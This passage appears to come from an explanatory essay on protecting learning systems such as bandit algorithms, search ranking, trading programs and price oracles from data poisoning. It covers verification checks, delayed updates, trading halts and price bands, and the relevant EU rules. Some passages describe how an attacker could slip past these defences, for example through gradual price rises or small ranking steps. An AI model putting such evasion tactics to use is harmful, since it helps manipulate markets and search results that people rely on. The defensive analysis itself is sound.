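An operator who can verify some of the feedback can do better. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) let an algorithm check the uncorrupted reward whenever it chooses. They proved that a number of checks that grows only as log T, where T is the number of rounds, is enough on average to restore normal performance however much the attacker tampers with the rest, and that no algorithm can do this with a number that grows more slowly.

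To recover fully from unlimited tampering, the algorithm must be free to make more checks when it needs them. A fixed budget of B checks is not enough if B becomes a negligible share of the visits. If the total amount of tampering, C, is also limited, the algorithm keeps regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, where T is the number of visits. With a million visits and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks help only if C is larger than that. Halving T/√B takes four times as many checks. This result also assumes that the attacker must choose the false reward before seeing which option the algorithm picked.

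Checking is harder in practice than in theory because a click doesn't come with a true value to look up. A search engine could pay trusted people to judge results, and a shop could give more weight to purchases, which cost more to fake than clicks. An attacker might then bribe the judges, or buy the product and return it. The operator should choose which queries to check at random and keep them secret, because an attacker who knows them will target others.

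Traders can check for false news by asking the supposed source or waiting for a second report. Either check would have exposed the Associated Press hoax of 2013, but a program that trades within seconds would have acted before the check was finished.

### Delayed updates and trading halts

A delay before learning, such as the 24 hours that Kloft and Laskov suggested, gives the operator time to find patterns that aren't visible in single data points. For click data, a day might be long enough to notice that 143 clicks on one rare result came from the same few accounts. But the search engine would also take a day longer to respond to a real event, and for a market maker, even a few seconds' delay could be expensive.

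An attacker who knows about the delay can start earlier, provided the false data look ordinary. A day's delay would make little difference to manipulated search suggestions, which stayed up for 34 days on average in the 2017 measurements. Human reviewers may notice things that automatic filters miss, but they can't read millions of clicks, so they are more useful for approving a few large changes, such as a page that jumps to the top for a valuable query. The attacker would then try to raise the page in smaller steps.

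Exchanges can impose a delay on everyone by halting trading. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. The Associated Press hoax lowered the index by 0.9%, far too little to trigger a halt.

Individual shares have tighter limits. For most of the day, trades in large US companies must stay within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. The limit is a good defence against a single extreme trade, and the pause might give a company enough time to deny a false report.

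However, the limit moves with recent prices, much as the boundary of the outlier detector moves when it retrains on what it accepts. A price that rises 4% every five minutes never breaches the limit but is 60% higher after an hour. An attacker would need enough money to hold the price up, and holding it up is difficult in a heavily traded share.

A price band could have greatly reduced the losses at Mango Markets, where the price rose more than thirteenfold in under half an hour. If the oracle had accepted only prices within 5% of its own five-minute average, its reported price could not have doubled in that time. Eisenberg's contracts would have been worth less than $40 million instead of over $200 million. But after a genuine crash, the same oracle would have kept overvaluing collateral, and people could have borrowed too much against it.

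Trading halts also stop honest traders from selling, and a manipulator might cause one on purpose to keep others from trading. They don't prevent spoofing that moves a price by a cent, or correct a program that has already learned from false data. Some other defences change what an attacker gains rather than what the program learns, as click-based pricing does for advertisements. Others put several models between a false report and a trade.

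### What the law requires

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require providers of those systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data. The article also covers evasion, the use of inputs designed to make a model err. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider will also have to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A search algorithm that learns from clicks on its own earlier rankings could create such a loop.

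Share trading and general web search are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 normally won't apply to them. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness and recruiting staff, so Article 15 could require a job site that uses AI to target job advertisements to protect that system from false clicks. Timber Hill's robot might not count as AI, because the Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

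The EU's Digital Services Act requires large search engines, including Google Search and Bing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. They must also consider how deliberate manipulation or automated use of their services contributes to those risks. False clicks that move one plumber above another in search results probably don't count as a systemic risk.

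The main EU rules for trading are in the financial markets directive MiFID II and its technical standards. Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs, limit their orders and be able to cancel them all at once. They must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member turns it back on.

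A strict throttle might have stopped Timber Hill's robot partway through the series of small purchases, leaving the trader with a large holding that the robot would no longer buy back. If the throttle's count restarted after a quiet period, a trader who knew this could wait longer between purchases, but the longer gaps would increase the risk of someone else's trade disturbing the price.
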